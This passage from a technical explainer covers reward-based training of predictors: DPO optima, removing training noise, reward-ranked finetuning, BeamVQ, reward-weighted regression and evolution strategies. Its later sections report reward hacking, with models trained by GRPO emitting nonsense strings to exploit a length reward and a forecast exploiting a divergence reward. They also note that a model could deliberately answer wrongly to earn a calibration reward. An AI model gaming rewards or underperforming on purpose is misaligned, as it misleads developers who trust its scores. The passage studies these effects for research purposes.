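which is lowest when σ(m) = p, or m = log( p / (1 − p) ). In the example, p = 80% gives a prediction of 11.4 and p = 95% gives 12.9. *Learning from Failures* (2026) proves a related result for actions that sometimes succeed and sometimes fail: DPO's optimum scores each action by the log-odds of success. These scores rank the actions correctly, but they don't maximise the average reward.

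Even when the loss has a finite optimum, that optimum can be a bad prediction. Suppose the model starts at 10, and a judge who wants 12 prefers it to both 11 and 13. The margins are f − 10 and −(f − 10), so the two pairs cancel out and the loss is lowest at 10. If the second comparison is between 12 and 14 instead, the loss is lowest at about 9.6, so training moves the prediction away from 12 even though the judge has been consistent.

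One remedy is to add a squared-error term that treats the preferred answer as a label. With only the original pair, 12 over 11, adding ½(f − 12)² to the loss puts the minimum at 12.1. This works if the preferred answer is good in itself. If the judge chose 18 over 20 but would have liked 12 best, the extra term would still pull the prediction towards 18.

Another remedy is to train a separate reward model whose reward can peak at some output, such as r(y) = −k(y − t)² with k > 0. If we fit it to the preferences for 12 over 11 and 12 over 13, the peak t falls at 12 by symmetry, and a policy gradient can then move the prediction to 12. A separate reward model therefore seems safer than DPO for a predictor with Gaussian noise of fixed width.

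### Switching the noise off

A predictor trained with added noise usually runs without it, because users want the same answer each time, whereas a language model samples both in training and in use. *Learning Optimal Deterministic Policies with Stochastic Policy Gradients* (Montenegro, Mussi and colleagues, 2024) describes training a controller with noise and then removing it as common practice, since random actions make controllers less safe, less reliable and harder to trace. But training finds the output that works best as the centre of the noise, and that output may be a poor choice once the noise is removed.

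Suppose a predictor chooses the load for a lorry with a weight limit of 1. The reward equals the load y up to the limit and is zero above it. The best fixed load is exactly 1. With Gaussian noise, a centre of 1 would put half the draws over the limit. The average reward for a centre f is

E[ R(y) ] = f · Φ(z) − s · φ(z), with z = (1 − f)/s

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Setting the derivative to zero gives the condition φ(z)/Φ(z) = s, which determines the best centre for each level of noise.

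| Noise s | Best centre with noise | Reward after switching the noise off |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 0 |

For moderate noise, training leaves a safety margin below the limit that the fixed prediction doesn't need. At s = 0.1, this margin loses 17% of the achievable reward. When s exceeds about 0.8, the best centre lies above the limit, because the draws that fall below the limit are then larger on average. The fixed prediction would then receive no reward.

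For some rewards, adding noise to the output doesn't change where the distribution should be centred. If the reward is −(y − t)², noise with variance s² lowers the average reward by s² wherever the centre lies, so the best centre is still t. *Image AID via continuous-time reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a setting of this kind, in which Gaussian noise is only "a learning device" and changes the objective by a constant that doesn't depend on the policy.

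Otherwise, developers face a trade-off. Montenegro and colleagues explain that less noise brings the training objective closer to the one that matters, but can make learning very slow or leave it stuck at a poor solution, as with the detector and its one-pixel noise. *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) tests this by training linear controllers that must keep a cost below a limit. It uses five levels of noise, with variances from 0.01 to 1, and compares each controller with its noise-free version. The best level is the one whose noise-free controller performs best while respecting the limit. A natural approach is to start with wide noise, reduce it during training, and choose between versions of the model by their reward with the noise off.

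Evolution strategies add noise to the parameters instead of the output. Each perturbed copy of the model gives one output per input, so the method never needs the probability of an output. But training still maximises an average over perturbed copies, so switching off the noise can shift the optimum, as it can with output noise.

### Choosing among fixed candidates

A predictor can score each item on a fixed list and turn the scores into probabilities, instead of returning any number. One example is a histogram head, an output layer that assigns a probability to each of a set of intervals. If the list is short, the program can sum over all of it to compute the partition function Z(x), which is infeasible for a language model. It can then calculate the best policy from the formula, without sampling.

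In the earlier shop example, missing units cost far more than surplus ones. Suppose the shop will order 100, 120 or 140 units, and the reference model gives these options probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Their average costs are €126.7, €80 and €33.3. With the negative cost as the reward and β = 40, the best policy gives them probabilities of 23%, 37% and 40%, so the most likely order changes from 100 to 140, the cheapest option. With β = 50, the most likely order would be 120. The prediction therefore jumps from one candidate to another as β changes, whereas with Gaussian noise and a smooth reward it usually moves gradually.

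A fixed list also handles preference pairs better. If each candidate has its own score, a preference for 12 over 11 raises the score of 12 and lowers that of 11, but gives no direct support to 15. Training may make the model overconfident in 12, but the pair no longer rewards moving past it. (In a real network, candidates share parameters, so their scores can still influence each other.)

The main drawback is lost precision, since the model can't return a number that isn't on the list. Longer lists help with a single output but not with several, because a box with 100 possible values for each of its four edges has 100 million combinations.

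### Writing numbers as tokens

Language models avoid such enormous lists by producing one token at a time, and a predictor can likewise produce a number one digit at a time. With eight binary digits, it can represent 256 values by making eight choices between 0 and 1. The probability of the whole number is the product of the probabilities of those choices. Sampling, log-probabilities and the KL penalty then all work as they do for text. Partly for this reason, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement-Aligned Probabilistic Weather Forecasting with Discrete Tokens*, encode the state of the global atmosphere as tokens.

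Standard training on tokens ignores how far apart numbers are. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the label is 100, and 101 and 200 each have one wrong digit, although 101 is off by 1 and 200 is off by 100. They trained their regressors on tokens in the usual way, then finetuned them with the negative squared error of the complete number as the reward. On the 100 datasets, now with binary digits, they averaged 128 draws to get each prediction.

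| Model | Average RMSE |
|---|---|
| Network with a single numerical output | 0.556 |
| Histogram head | 0.544 |
| Binary digits, before reward finetuning | 0.533 |
| Binary digits, after GRPO | 0.527 |
| Binary digits, after ReMax | 0.515 |

ReMax is a form of REINFORCE whose baseline is the reward of the greedy output, which takes the most likely token at each step. It reduced the error by about 3%. More than half of the total improvement over the network with a single numerical output came from switching the output to digits, before any reward finetuning.

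A model with a distribution over numbers still has to return a single number, and the most likely one is often a bad choice. Suppose a model predicting a star rating assigns 40% probability to one star, 30% to four and 30% to five. The most likely rating is 1, but the mean is 3.1. If the probabilities are correct, the expected squared error is 7.5 for the most likely rating and 3.1 for the mean. For other loss functions, the best choice is a different statistic, such as the median or a quantile.

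*Better Autoregressive Regression with LLMs via Regression-Aware Fine-Tuning* (Lukasik, Meng and colleagues, 2025) proves that the most likely number can be far from the mean even if the model has learned the true distribution perfectly. If labels range from 0 to N, the two can differ by as much as N/2. Predicting the mean avoids this error, but the mean is sensitive to small errors in the probabilities. A KL divergence of ε between the true distribution and the model's can produce a squared error of (N/4)² · ε in the mean. With labels from 0 to 100 and a divergence of 0.01, the squared error can be 6.25, which puts the mean off by 2.5.

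Their solution is to train the mean itself. Regression-aware fine-tuning minimises

L = ( label − Σ p(y|x) · y )²

where the sum runs over a fixed grid of numbers. (Its acronym, RAFT, is also the name of reward-ranked finetuning, a different method.) The program computes the sum directly and differentiates through it, so it needs no sampling and no policy gradient. The grid can be coarse. As long as it contains the smallest and largest possible labels, the mean can take any value between them. A probability of 32.5% for one star and 67.5% for five stars gives a prediction of 3.7.

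In one test, the team finetuned Gemma-2, Google's family of language models, to predict the star ratings of Amazon reviews of wireless products. The table gives the RMSE in stars for two model sizes.

| Method | 2 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Token training, most likely rating | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Token training, mean rating | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Separate numerical output layer | 0.51 | 0.46 |
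| Regression-aware fine-tuning | 0.47 | 0.45 |

Switching from the most likely rating to the mean helped the smaller model slightly and hurt the larger one. Both methods that trained directly on squared error did much better, with little difference between them. When training started from random parameters instead of a pretrained model, regression-aware fine-tuning did far worse than the numerical output layer. For the smaller model, the RMSEs were 1.85 and 0.94, respectively. The advantage of regression-aware fine-tuning therefore seems to come from what the language model learned about predicting digits during pretraining.

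The rule for combining outputs can also be learned. In *Reasoning-Intensive Regression*, Tchuindjo and Khattab (2026) sample three answers from a language model and train a small network to combine them into one number.

### Is a tokenised predictor still non-generative?

If "non-generative" describes how a model is used, whether a model qualifies depends on the last step in producing its output. A model that returns the mean over a fixed grid gives the same number every time, so it is a predictor even if the network inside it is a language model. The model of Pinto and colleagues is a policy during training, when they sample its outputs, but a predictor during evaluation, when they take the most likely token at each step. The mean of 128 draws is a borderline case, since a second run would give a slightly different number. The weather model of Li and colleagues is generative because it gives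 users random draws as separate forecasts.

The distinction matters for training because a reward for individual draws can conflict with how the developer combines them. Suppose the label is 3 and the model returns 1 or 5 with equal probability. The mean of many draws matches the label, but each draw has a squared error of 4. In general, the average squared error of the draws is the squared error of their mean plus their variance. Training on the reward of each draw therefore reduces the variance as well as the error of the mean, and without a KL penalty the best policy puts all its probability on a single number.

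Chen and colleagues observed this narrowing during reward finetuning, when the entropy of the output distribution, a measure of its spread, fell by more than half. Single draws became more accurate, but the original model did better when the team took many draws and kept the one closest to the label. A user who only wants the mean loses nothing, but the shop needs the 0.9 quantile, which it can no longer read from a distribution that has collapsed around the mean. It would have to finetune on its own costs or keep the original model to estimate the range of demand.

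## How does reward-ranked finetuning work on a predictor?

Reward-ranked finetuning produces several candidate outputs for each input, keeps the one with the highest reward and trains the model on it as if it were a recorded label. The method needs a source of candidates, but it doesn't need log-probabilities or the gradient of the reward, so a predictor can train with its usual squared-error loss.

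### The original algorithm

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, described the method for generative models. Each round has three steps:

1. Take a batch of inputs and sample K outputs for each from the current model.
2. Score the outputs with a reward model and keep the best one for each input.
3. Finetune the model on these winners.

Each new round of RAFT samples from the model improved in the previous round, and training continues until the reward stops rising. The experiment started from a LLaMA-7B language model already finetuned on good responses. With 32 responses sampled per prompt (K = 32), the model's average reward on new prompts rose from 0.77 to 2.29, compared with 2.08 for the main PPO baseline. RAFT also needs only one model in memory at a time, whereas PPO typically needs four.

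The gain from a single round is limited. If rewards span a range of B, the best of K outputs beats the average output by at most B · √(½ log K) on average. Going from 8 outputs to 32 raises this limit by only 29%. In one set of tests, the same change raised the final reward from 2.18 to 2.33.

*A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared RAFT with GRPO on mathematics problems. RAFT reached 52.3% accuracy and GRPO 56.3%. RAFT learned faster at first, but training only on the highest-reward samples quickly made its outputs less varied, and GRPO overtook it.

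RAFT can include the KL penalty in each reward, as PPO does, before ranking the candidates. For a predictor with Gaussian noise of fixed width, the penalty has no effect in the first round, when π and the reference model π₀ are the same. In later rounds, it favours candidates on the reference model's side of the current prediction.

### Where can a predictor's candidates come from?

The simplest way to generate candidates is to add Gaussian noise to the prediction, which works for a house price but poorly for a weather map. Suppose a map has 10,000 cells and the prediction is off by 1 degree in each, for a total squared error of 10,000. If we add independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees to every cell, a candidate beats the prediction only if the noise moves it towards the truth by more than five standard deviations, which almost never happens. With a standard deviation of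 0.01 degrees, about 31% of candidates beat the prediction, but the best of 32 lowers the total squared error only to about 9,997.

Other sources of candidates change many cells together. Dropout switches off random units of a network during training, and leaving it on afterwards gives a different output on each run. An ensemble of separately trained predictors gives one candidate per member. A developer can also alter the input slightly, as weather services have long done with the initial state of the atmosphere. But these candidates vary only where the networks disagree or are sensitive to their inputs. If every member of an ensemble underestimates heavy rain, the best candidate will probably underestimate it too.

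A stronger model can supply better candidates. Dong and colleagues finetuned GPT-Neo-2.7B, a smaller language model, which reached a reward of 0.21 when trained on its own highest-reward outputs and 0.74 when trained on those of LLaMA-7B.

If a model makes a sequence of discrete choices, a developer can search over possible sequences. *Learning When to Refine* (2026) does this for a neural solver of physical equations that has a limited computing budget. The search tries different sequences of refinement decisions and ranks them by the solution's error against the true solution. The solver then learns to imitate the best sequence.

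### BeamVQ: searching over quantised forecasts

*BeamVQ* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) applies reward-ranked finetuning to deterministic forecasters of weather and fluids. It produces candidate forecasts by quantising the model's internal representation. The forecaster's encoder compresses its input into vectors, and a learned codebook holds 1,024 vectors of 64 numbers each. Ordinary vector quantisation replaces each encoded vector with the nearest codebook entry, which a decoder turns into a forecast map. BeamVQ instead takes the K nearest entries, with K = 5 or 10, and decodes each into a different map.

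BeamVQ uses beam search for forecasts with several steps. It extends each of K sequences of maps in K ways, then keeps the K best of the resulting K² sequences. With K = 5, a forecast of 100 steps requires about 2,500 maps. Predicting ten steps at once reduces this to 250.

The 2024 version scores sequences on three physical measures. The first is the divergence of the velocity field, which should be zero in an incompressible fluid. The other two are the turbulent kinetic energy and how that energy is spread over eddies of different sizes.

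Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *BeamVQ*, a revised version of the paper, also use the critical success index (CSI), a standard measure for forecasts of extreme events:

CSI = hits / (hits + misses + false alarms)

Suppose a model predicts heavy rain in ten grid cells, and heavy rain falls in six of them and in two others. The CSI is 6/(6 + 2 + 4) = 0.5. Correct predictions of no heavy rain don't count, so a model can't score well on rare events by never predicting them. The CSI is also the intersection over union of the predicted and observed areas. Like other metrics with a threshold, it has a gradient of zero almost everywhere.

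The two versions train differently. In the 2024 version, the model trained only on real data for the first 100 epochs (passes through the data). Training then added the model's own best sequences every 50 epochs until epoch 200, and every 10 epochs from then until epoch 500. These sequences stayed in the training set alongside the real labels, and the loss was still squared error. The paper's formula adds the best sequence for each input and any others above a threshold, but its pseudocode adds only the best one.

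In 2025, the team first trained the forecaster on real labels. They then trained a separate quantiser on its forecasts and froze the quantiser. In the final stage, they scored each candidate against the true next state. The loss combined the squared error of the best candidate with the squared distance between the forecast and the average of the top candidates.

Both versions report results for ten base models on five datasets. The average reduction in mean squared error was 39% for shallow water, 36% for turbulence, 35% for storms, 34% for simulated fires and 19% for convection, the flow of a heated fluid. In the 2024 version, only one combination got worse: the error of ResNet, an image network, rose from 0.160 to 0.256 on convection. The 2025 version changes the 0.256 to 0.128 but still reports the convection average as 19%, although the new figure implies about 27%.

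Wang and colleagues also tested three base models on marine heatwaves, which are rare and have little data, and reduced the error by 12% to 33%. They repeated some of the main experiments five times. Most gains were far larger than the variation between runs, but one model's error on storms fell only from 0.0057 ± 0.0005 to 0.0053 ± 0.0006.

The team removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. The table shows the turbulence results for the Fourier Neural Operator (FNO), one of the base models. Energy error is the relative error in turbulent kinetic energy.

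| Variant | Mean squared error | Energy error |
|---|---|---|
| FNO alone | 0.224 | 0.396 |
| FNO with ordinary quantisation | 0.187 | 0.365 |
| BeamVQ without beam search | 0.121 | 0.200 |
| BeamVQ without self-training | 0.112 | 0.187 |
| BeamVQ, choosing by squared error | 0.165 | 0.285 |
| Full BeamVQ | 0.101 | 0.157 |

BeamVQ also uses beam search when it forecasts, so its gains don't all come from finetuning. Without training on its own top-ranked forecasts, it still achieved about 91% of the full method's reduction in squared error. Self-training seems to matter more when beam search is removed, since the self-trained variant still did much better than ordinary quantisation. But that variant may have chosen between candidates at forecast time, so the table can't show how well the finetuned forecaster would do by itself.

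Choosing by squared error gave a higher squared error than choosing by physical measures. This may be because calculating squared error requires the true future, which isn't available when the search makes a forecast. Calculating the CSI also requires the true future.

*Spatiotemporal Forecasting as Planning* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports the same squared errors for a successor to BeamVQ and adds CSI results. On storms, the CSI rose by an average of 30%, for example from 0.55 to 0.70 for one model. Training took about 1.4 times as long as for the base models, and each forecast took seven to nine times as long because of the search. The team also tried DPO directly, but training often collapsed.

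### Reward-weighted regression

Reward-ranked finetuning discards every candidate except the winner. Reward-weighted regression is a softer version that keeps them all but gives better ones more weight. Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, developed it for robot arms. (The object detector GIRL-DETR also has a reward-weighted training stage.) Their controller adds Gaussian noise to its motor commands and then minimises

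L = Σ wᵢ · ( f(xᵢ; θ) − yᵢ )²

where yᵢ is a command it tried and wᵢ is a positive weight that grows with the reward. If cᵢ is the command's cost, the weight is proportional to exp(−τcᵢ). The method raises τ as costs fall, so it becomes more selective. It also sets the width of the noise to the weighted spread of commands around the new predictions.

In simulation, an arm with three joints learned almost optimal commands in about two hours of real-time training. An arm with seven joints trained for about six hours and followed its target paths almost as well, but its commands were further from the optimum.

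The weights can't be negative, because a negative weight on a squared error would reward the model for moving infinitely far from a bad candidate. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) likewise notes that, for language models, removing samples with negative rewards keeps the objective bounded and training stable.

To see what the method optimises, let u(y) be the weight for an output y. The aim is to raise J(π), the average of u over outputs from the policy π. Let π_old be the current policy, and define q(y) = π_old(y) · u(y) / J(π_old), which is the distribution of the weighted candidates. Since the logarithm is concave,

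log J(π) ≥ average over q of log( π(y) · u(y) / q(y) )

and the two sides are equal when π = π_old. The new policy affects the right-hand side only through the average of log π(y). For Gaussian noise of fixed width, raising that average means lowering the weighted squared error. An exact round of training therefore can't lower the average of u while the noise is on.

Reward-ranked finetuning also fits this form. Suppose a share F of the current model's outputs have a lower reward than an output y. If there are no ties, keeping the best of K outputs is equivalent to giving y a weight of K · F^(K−1). With K = 8, the best possible output has a weight of 8 and the median output has a weight of 0.06. Each exact round therefore can't lower the probability that an output of the new model beats K − 1 outputs of the old one. With rewards of 0 or 1, training on successes is close to a policy gradient.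 *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the expected gradients differ only by a factor equal to the success rate.

*Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) proves that repeated rounds reach the best policy if the model can represent any distribution and the weights are a linear function of the reward. It also shows that a deterministic policy never improves, so a predictor must have some noise, and that some increasing transformations of the reward change the best policy, contrary to what Peters and Schaal had assumed.

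The choice of weights can matter, as in the shop from earlier, where a missing unit costs €9 and a surplus unit €1. Suppose the candidate orders each day are the three equally likely levels of demand, 80, 100 and 140, and the reward uses that day's actual demand. The winner is always the order that equals demand, so squared-error training on the winners gives their mean, 106.7, instead of the best order, 140. If we instead weight every candidate by €600 minus its cost and pool the days, the first round gives 111. Repeating this with the new probabilities for the three orders eventually puts all the weight on 140.

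### When the average of good answers is a bad answer

Both methods can fail when good answers lie far apart. Suppose a robot approaches an obstacle one metre wide and can pass safely one metre to the left (−1) or one metre to the right (+1). Training on both answers minimises

(f + 1)² + (f − 1)² = 2f² + 2

which is lowest at f = 0, so the robot drives into the middle of the obstacle.

Peters and Schaal faced a similar problem, because many motor commands can produce the same movement of a robot's hand, but the average of those commands may not. They divided the arm's possible states into small regions and trained a linear controller in each. Within a region, the movement depends almost linearly on the command, so the average of several correct commands is also correct. This doesn't help with the obstacle, because the left and right routes are far apart even from the same state.

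Keeping one winner per input avoids averaging the two routes for that input. But if the robot meets almost the same situation a thousand times and the winners are evenly split between left and right, a smooth network will still learn the middle route. The same can happen if the real label is left and the winner is right, or if winners from earlier rounds stay in the training data. The 2025 version of BeamVQ averages its top candidates by design, so it could blur two plausible storm tracks into one.

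Replacing the winners in every round can break the tie. Suppose the prediction starts 10 cm to the right of the middle, the noise has a standard deviation of one metre, and training uses one safe candidate chosen at random for each of many similar inputs. Slightly more of these candidates pass on the right, so the average moves to 16 cm after one round and to 57 cm after four, just clear of the obstacle. Another remedy is to subtract from each candidate's reward, before ranking, a small penalty for its distance from the current prediction, so that the winners for similar inputs tend to fall on the same side.

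### Training on the model's own errors

*Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (2025) points out that if a model keeps only correct answers, most of its training data will come from easy inputs. Limiting the number of answers kept per input may help. In *Aletheia* (2026), which trains language models to judge code, RAFT scored 51.2 when it used every correct response and 67.2 when it used at most five per group. Always keeping the single best candidate for each input gives hard inputs equal weight, but the best candidate for a hard input may still be wrong and make a poor label.

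Top-ranked outputs can also score well because of flaws in the reward. For example, a reward for low divergence gives a perfect score to a forecast of no wind anywhere. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) warns that repeated training on top outputs can make a model collapse onto patterns that score well, even if they are unnatural.

Real labels limit this drift. Suppose a flaw in the reward makes every winner one unit higher than the current prediction f. If the model trains only on winners, its prediction rises by one unit every round without end. If it gives the real label y and the latest winner equal weight, the new prediction is the midpoint of y and f + 1, so training settles at y + 1. With nine times as much weight on the winner, it settles at y + 9. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize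 Human Preferences* (2024) proves a related result for generative models, that retraining on selected outputs maximises the expected reward. Its stability results cover training that includes some real data in every round.

BeamVQ keeps its real labels, but their share can shrink as it adds winners. The 2024 schedule allows about 32 additions over 500 epochs. If each addition included a new sequence for every input, real labels would make up 3% of the final training set. A developer can prevent this by fixing the share of real labels or by replacing old winners. But if the labels are a poor proxy, as medical costs were for patients' needs, keeping them also pulls the model back towards the error that finetuning was meant to correct.

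## How do evolution strategies train a predictor?

Evolution strategies (ES) add noise to a model's parameters instead of its output. They score many noisy copies of the model and move the original parameters towards the perturbations that scored well. Unlike reward-ranked finetuning, ES doesn't need candidate outputs to use as labels, and a single score can cover many predictions.

### The gradient estimate

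Let R(θ) be the score of a predictor with parameters θ, such as its mean average precision on a set of images. ES maximises the average score of the noisy copies,

J(θ) = E[ R(θ + s · ε) ]

where ε holds an independent standard normal draw for each parameter and s is the noise scale. A copy's parameters, θ′ = θ + s · ε, follow a normal distribution centred on θ. The gradient of its log-density with respect to θ is (θ′ − θ)/s², which equals ε/s. The identity behind REINFORCE then gives

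∇J(θ) = E[ R(θ + s · ε) · ε ] / s

The gradient is the average of reward times perturbation, divided by the noise scale, and is estimated by averaging over N perturbed copies of the predictor. The only probability density in the derivation is that of the noise, which the developer chose, so the predictor doesn't have to produce log-probabilities and the reward doesn't have to be differentiable.

To check the formula, suppose the model has one parameter, R(θ) = −(θ − 3)², and θ = 1. The score of a copy is then −4 + 4sε − s²ε². Multiplying by ε and averaging gives 4s, because ε and ε³ average zero and ε² averages one. Dividing by s gives 4, which is the true slope at θ = 1.

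### One generation

Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, made the estimate less erratic with two additions. They tested every perturbation in both directions, ε and −ε, and they replaced the raw scores with ranks. One generation then has five steps:

1. Draw N/2 perturbations.
2. Make two copies of the model from each, θ + s · ε and θ − s · ε.
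3. Run all N copies on the same data and compute each copy's score.
4. Rank the scores and replace them with evenly spaced values, for example from −½ to ½.
5. Multiply each perturbation by its rank value, average, divide by s, and move θ a small step in the resulting direction.

Suppose a recommender adds up two features of each post with weights 0.50 and 0.20, and its developer wants to raise a ranking metric averaged over all users. With s = 0.1 and perturbations ε₁ = (1.0, −0.5) and ε₂ = (−0.4, 1.2), the four copies might score as follows.

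| Copy | Weights | Ranking metric | Rank value |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ + s · ε₁ | 0.60, 0.15 | 0.62 | ½ |
| θ − s · ε₁ | 0.40, 0.25 | 0.58 | −⅙ |
| θ + s · ε₂ | 0.46, 0.32 | 0.55 | −½ |
| θ − s · ε₂ | 0.54, 0.08 | 0.61 | ⅙ |

The rank values give ε₁ a total weight of ⅔ and ε₂ a total weight of −⅔. The weighted sum of ε₁ and ε₂ is (0.93, −1.13), and dividing it by N · s = 0.4 gives (2.33, −2.83). With a step size of 0.01, the new weights are 0.523 and 0.172. The program then discards the copies and repeats the process from the new weights.

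Because the update uses ranks, it would have been the same if the best copy had scored 0.95 instead of 0.62. This limits the influence of a copy that scored high by chance. Mirroring cancels anything that affects both copies of a pair equally, such as the difficulty of the data.

### Scores for a whole dataset

A program can compute the reward R from all of a copy's outputs together. Pinto and colleagues had to replace panoptic quality with a reward for each image, but with ES a developer could evaluate each copy by its panoptic quality. A developer could also use the correlation between forecasts and outcomes, which can't be computed from a single forecast. A hospital could reward each copy for finding sick patients and subtract a penalty for the gap in illness between Black and White patients with equal scores.

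*Non-linear PCA via Evolution Strategies* (2026) uses ES for a score of this kind, which depends on the covariance matrix of a whole dataset. The paper's stated reasons are that the score isn't differentiable and that the network has no distribution over outputs for a policy gradient to sample from. The second reason seems stronger, because the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix have gradients when they are distinct.

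A policy gradient can also handle a pooled score if the developer adds noise to every prediction and treats all the predictions as one long action. But the noise on each prediction then obscures the effect of the others. Salimans and colleagues argue similarly that, for controllers, the variance of a policy gradient grows almost in proportion to the number of actions in an episode, while the variance of ES doesn't depend on the number of actions. The variance of ES grows with the number of parameters instead. ES therefore isn't always better. If a score pools 10,000 predictions from a model with 10 million parameters, noise on the predictions has far fewer dimensions than noise on the parameters.

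### From controllers to language models

ES dates from the 1960s, but Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI showed that it could compete with reinforcement learning when training neural networks to control simulated robots and play Atari games. Their machines shared random seeds, so each could reconstruct the others' perturbations and had to send only one score. With 1,440 parallel workers, a simulated humanoid learned to walk in under 10 minutes. On Atari, one hour of ES used about as much computation as a published one-day run of A3C, a policy gradient method. ES did better on 23 games and worse on 28. It needed 3 to 10 times as much data to match A3C on most games.

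*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applied ES to all the parameters of language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using only 30 copies per generation. Each copy took the most likely token at every step, so the models were predictors in the sense used here during training. The main task was Countdown, which requires combining given numbers to reach a target. The table shows accuracy for four of the seven models, and the GRPO results use the better of two settings.

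| Model | Before finetuning | PPO | GRPO | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2% | 55.1% | 54.2% | 66.8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4% | 11.2% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1% | 42.8% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

Later comparisons are less favourable to ES. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found GRPO slightly ahead on almost every task. On Countdown with Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO scored 56.4% and ES 53.0%, whereas Qiu and colleagues had reported 14.8% and 37.3%. GRPO's result therefore depends heavily on its implementation and settings, and a weak baseline may explain much of the original gap. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) tested a newer 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and found that ES beat GRPO on all four tasks when ES ran for 300 generations.

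Qiu and colleagues also claim that ES is less prone to reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting flaws in the reward. They rewarded a model for giving answers close in length to the shortest correct one. Models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of nonsense symbols when the KL penalty was weak or absent. Models trained with ES had no KL penalty and never did this in their runs. They suggest this is because ES maximises the average score of many models with similar parameters, so an exploit that works only at one precise setting adds little to that average.

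This explanation covers only narrow exploits. The windless forecast, which exploits a reward for low divergence, is a broad one. Copies that predict almost no wind score nearly as well, so ES could still reach it. The evidence also comes from only one task and one model.

### Scoring two outputs together

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, asked a model a trivia question and, in a separate conversation, asked whether it knew the answer. They gave one point for a correct answer and one for a self-report that matched whether the answer was correct. If they had rewarded only the match, the model could have earned the reward by answering wrongly on purpose and saying that it didn't know.

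The statistic used to measure the result, d′, is zero if the model claims to know the answer equally often when it is right and when it is wrong. In Qwen2.5-3B, d′ rose from 0.29 to 1.02, and the share of correct answers rose from 36% to 51%. In the 1.5-billion-parameter version, d′ rose from 0.20 to 0.93 while accuracy fell by one point, so the model got better at judging whether it knew an answer without getting more answers right.

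Park and colleagues chose evolution strategies (ES) because backpropagation can't compute a gradient across two separate runs of the model. A policy gradient could in principle give both sampled outputs the joint reward, but ES needs no special handling for a joint reward. A developer could use ES in the same way to reward a detector for finding the same pedestrian in a photograph and its mirror image.

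### Cheaper perturbations

Running many copies of a large model is slow because each has its own weights. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, perturb each weight matrix with a low-rank matrix,

E = A · Bᵀ / √r

where A and B are thin random matrices with r columns each. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, a full perturbation has 16.8 million numbers, but with r = 1 the program needs only 8,192. All copies share the original weights, and each adds a small correction. This made training about a hundred times faster for billion-parameter models with large populations. The update isn't restricted to low rank, since it adds up the perturbations of many copies.

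The team used this method to train a small language model from scratch on a single GPU, with 1,048,576 copies of the model per generation. The model reached a slightly lower test loss than a transformer trained by backpropagation on the same amount of data per step, but its training took about 180 times as many GPU-hours.

Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, show that the low-rank shortcut reduces accuracy only slightly. If the score is locally linear, perturbations with r = 1 raise the variance of the estimate by only 0.098% for a layer of this size. They also drop the mirrored copies and compare each copy's score with the average of the others, which tests twice as many directions with the same amount of compute. Given the same training time, this method did significantly better than mirrored pairs in 11 of 14 tests on language models with up to 14 billion parameters, and significantly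 worse in none.

### Tests on pretrained predictors

There is little evidence on how well ES finetunes pretrained regressors, detectors or forecasters. The closest test is *Can Large Language Models Optimize Pretrained Neural Network Weights?* (Salem, 2026), which edited pretrained YOLO26 object detectors without gradients. One of its search methods was CMA-ES, an older form of ES that also adapts the shape of its noise. CMA-ES adjusted a few numbers, such as the scale of a block of weights, and scored each version by mean average precision on 1,000 images. The table shows the change, in percentage points, for the smallest detector.

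| Versions tried | Runs | Images used in the search | 1,500 other images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | +0.11 | −0.03 |
| 50 | 3 | +0.20 | −0.06 |
| 250 | 1 | +0.28 | −0.12 |

A longer search improved results on the images it used but not on other images, which suggests overfitting. In a repeat with five runs on a larger detector, results on the other images changed by an average of +0.004 points (confidence interval −0.026 to +0.034). These results are discouraging, but Salem varied only a few numbers at a time, and the detectors had already trained on labels from the same dataset. A reward that differed more from the original loss might leave more room for improvement.

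*Evolutionary fine tuning of quantized convolution-based deep learning models* (2026) describes a related method that randomly mutates one layer at a time in a pretrained network with low-precision weights. The method selects among the mutated networks instead of estimating a gradient.

### Can a few copies search millions of dimensions?

Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, split an ES update into a useful part along the true gradient and a random part at right angles to it. For a locally linear score, the random part is about √(d/N) times as long as the useful part, where d is the number of parameters and N is the number of copies. With 30 copies, the ratio is about 15,000 for a model with 7 billion parameters, and it would be about 280 for the smallest YOLO26 detector, which has 2.4 million.

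Training can still work because most random directions barely affect the score. For example, Salimans and colleagues point out that duplicating every input of a linear regressor doubles its parameters but doesn't make the problem harder. Dailey and colleagues found that a language model kept improving even though all 30 copies scored worse than the original for much of training. Salimans and colleagues had assumed that the original could improve only if some copies beat it.

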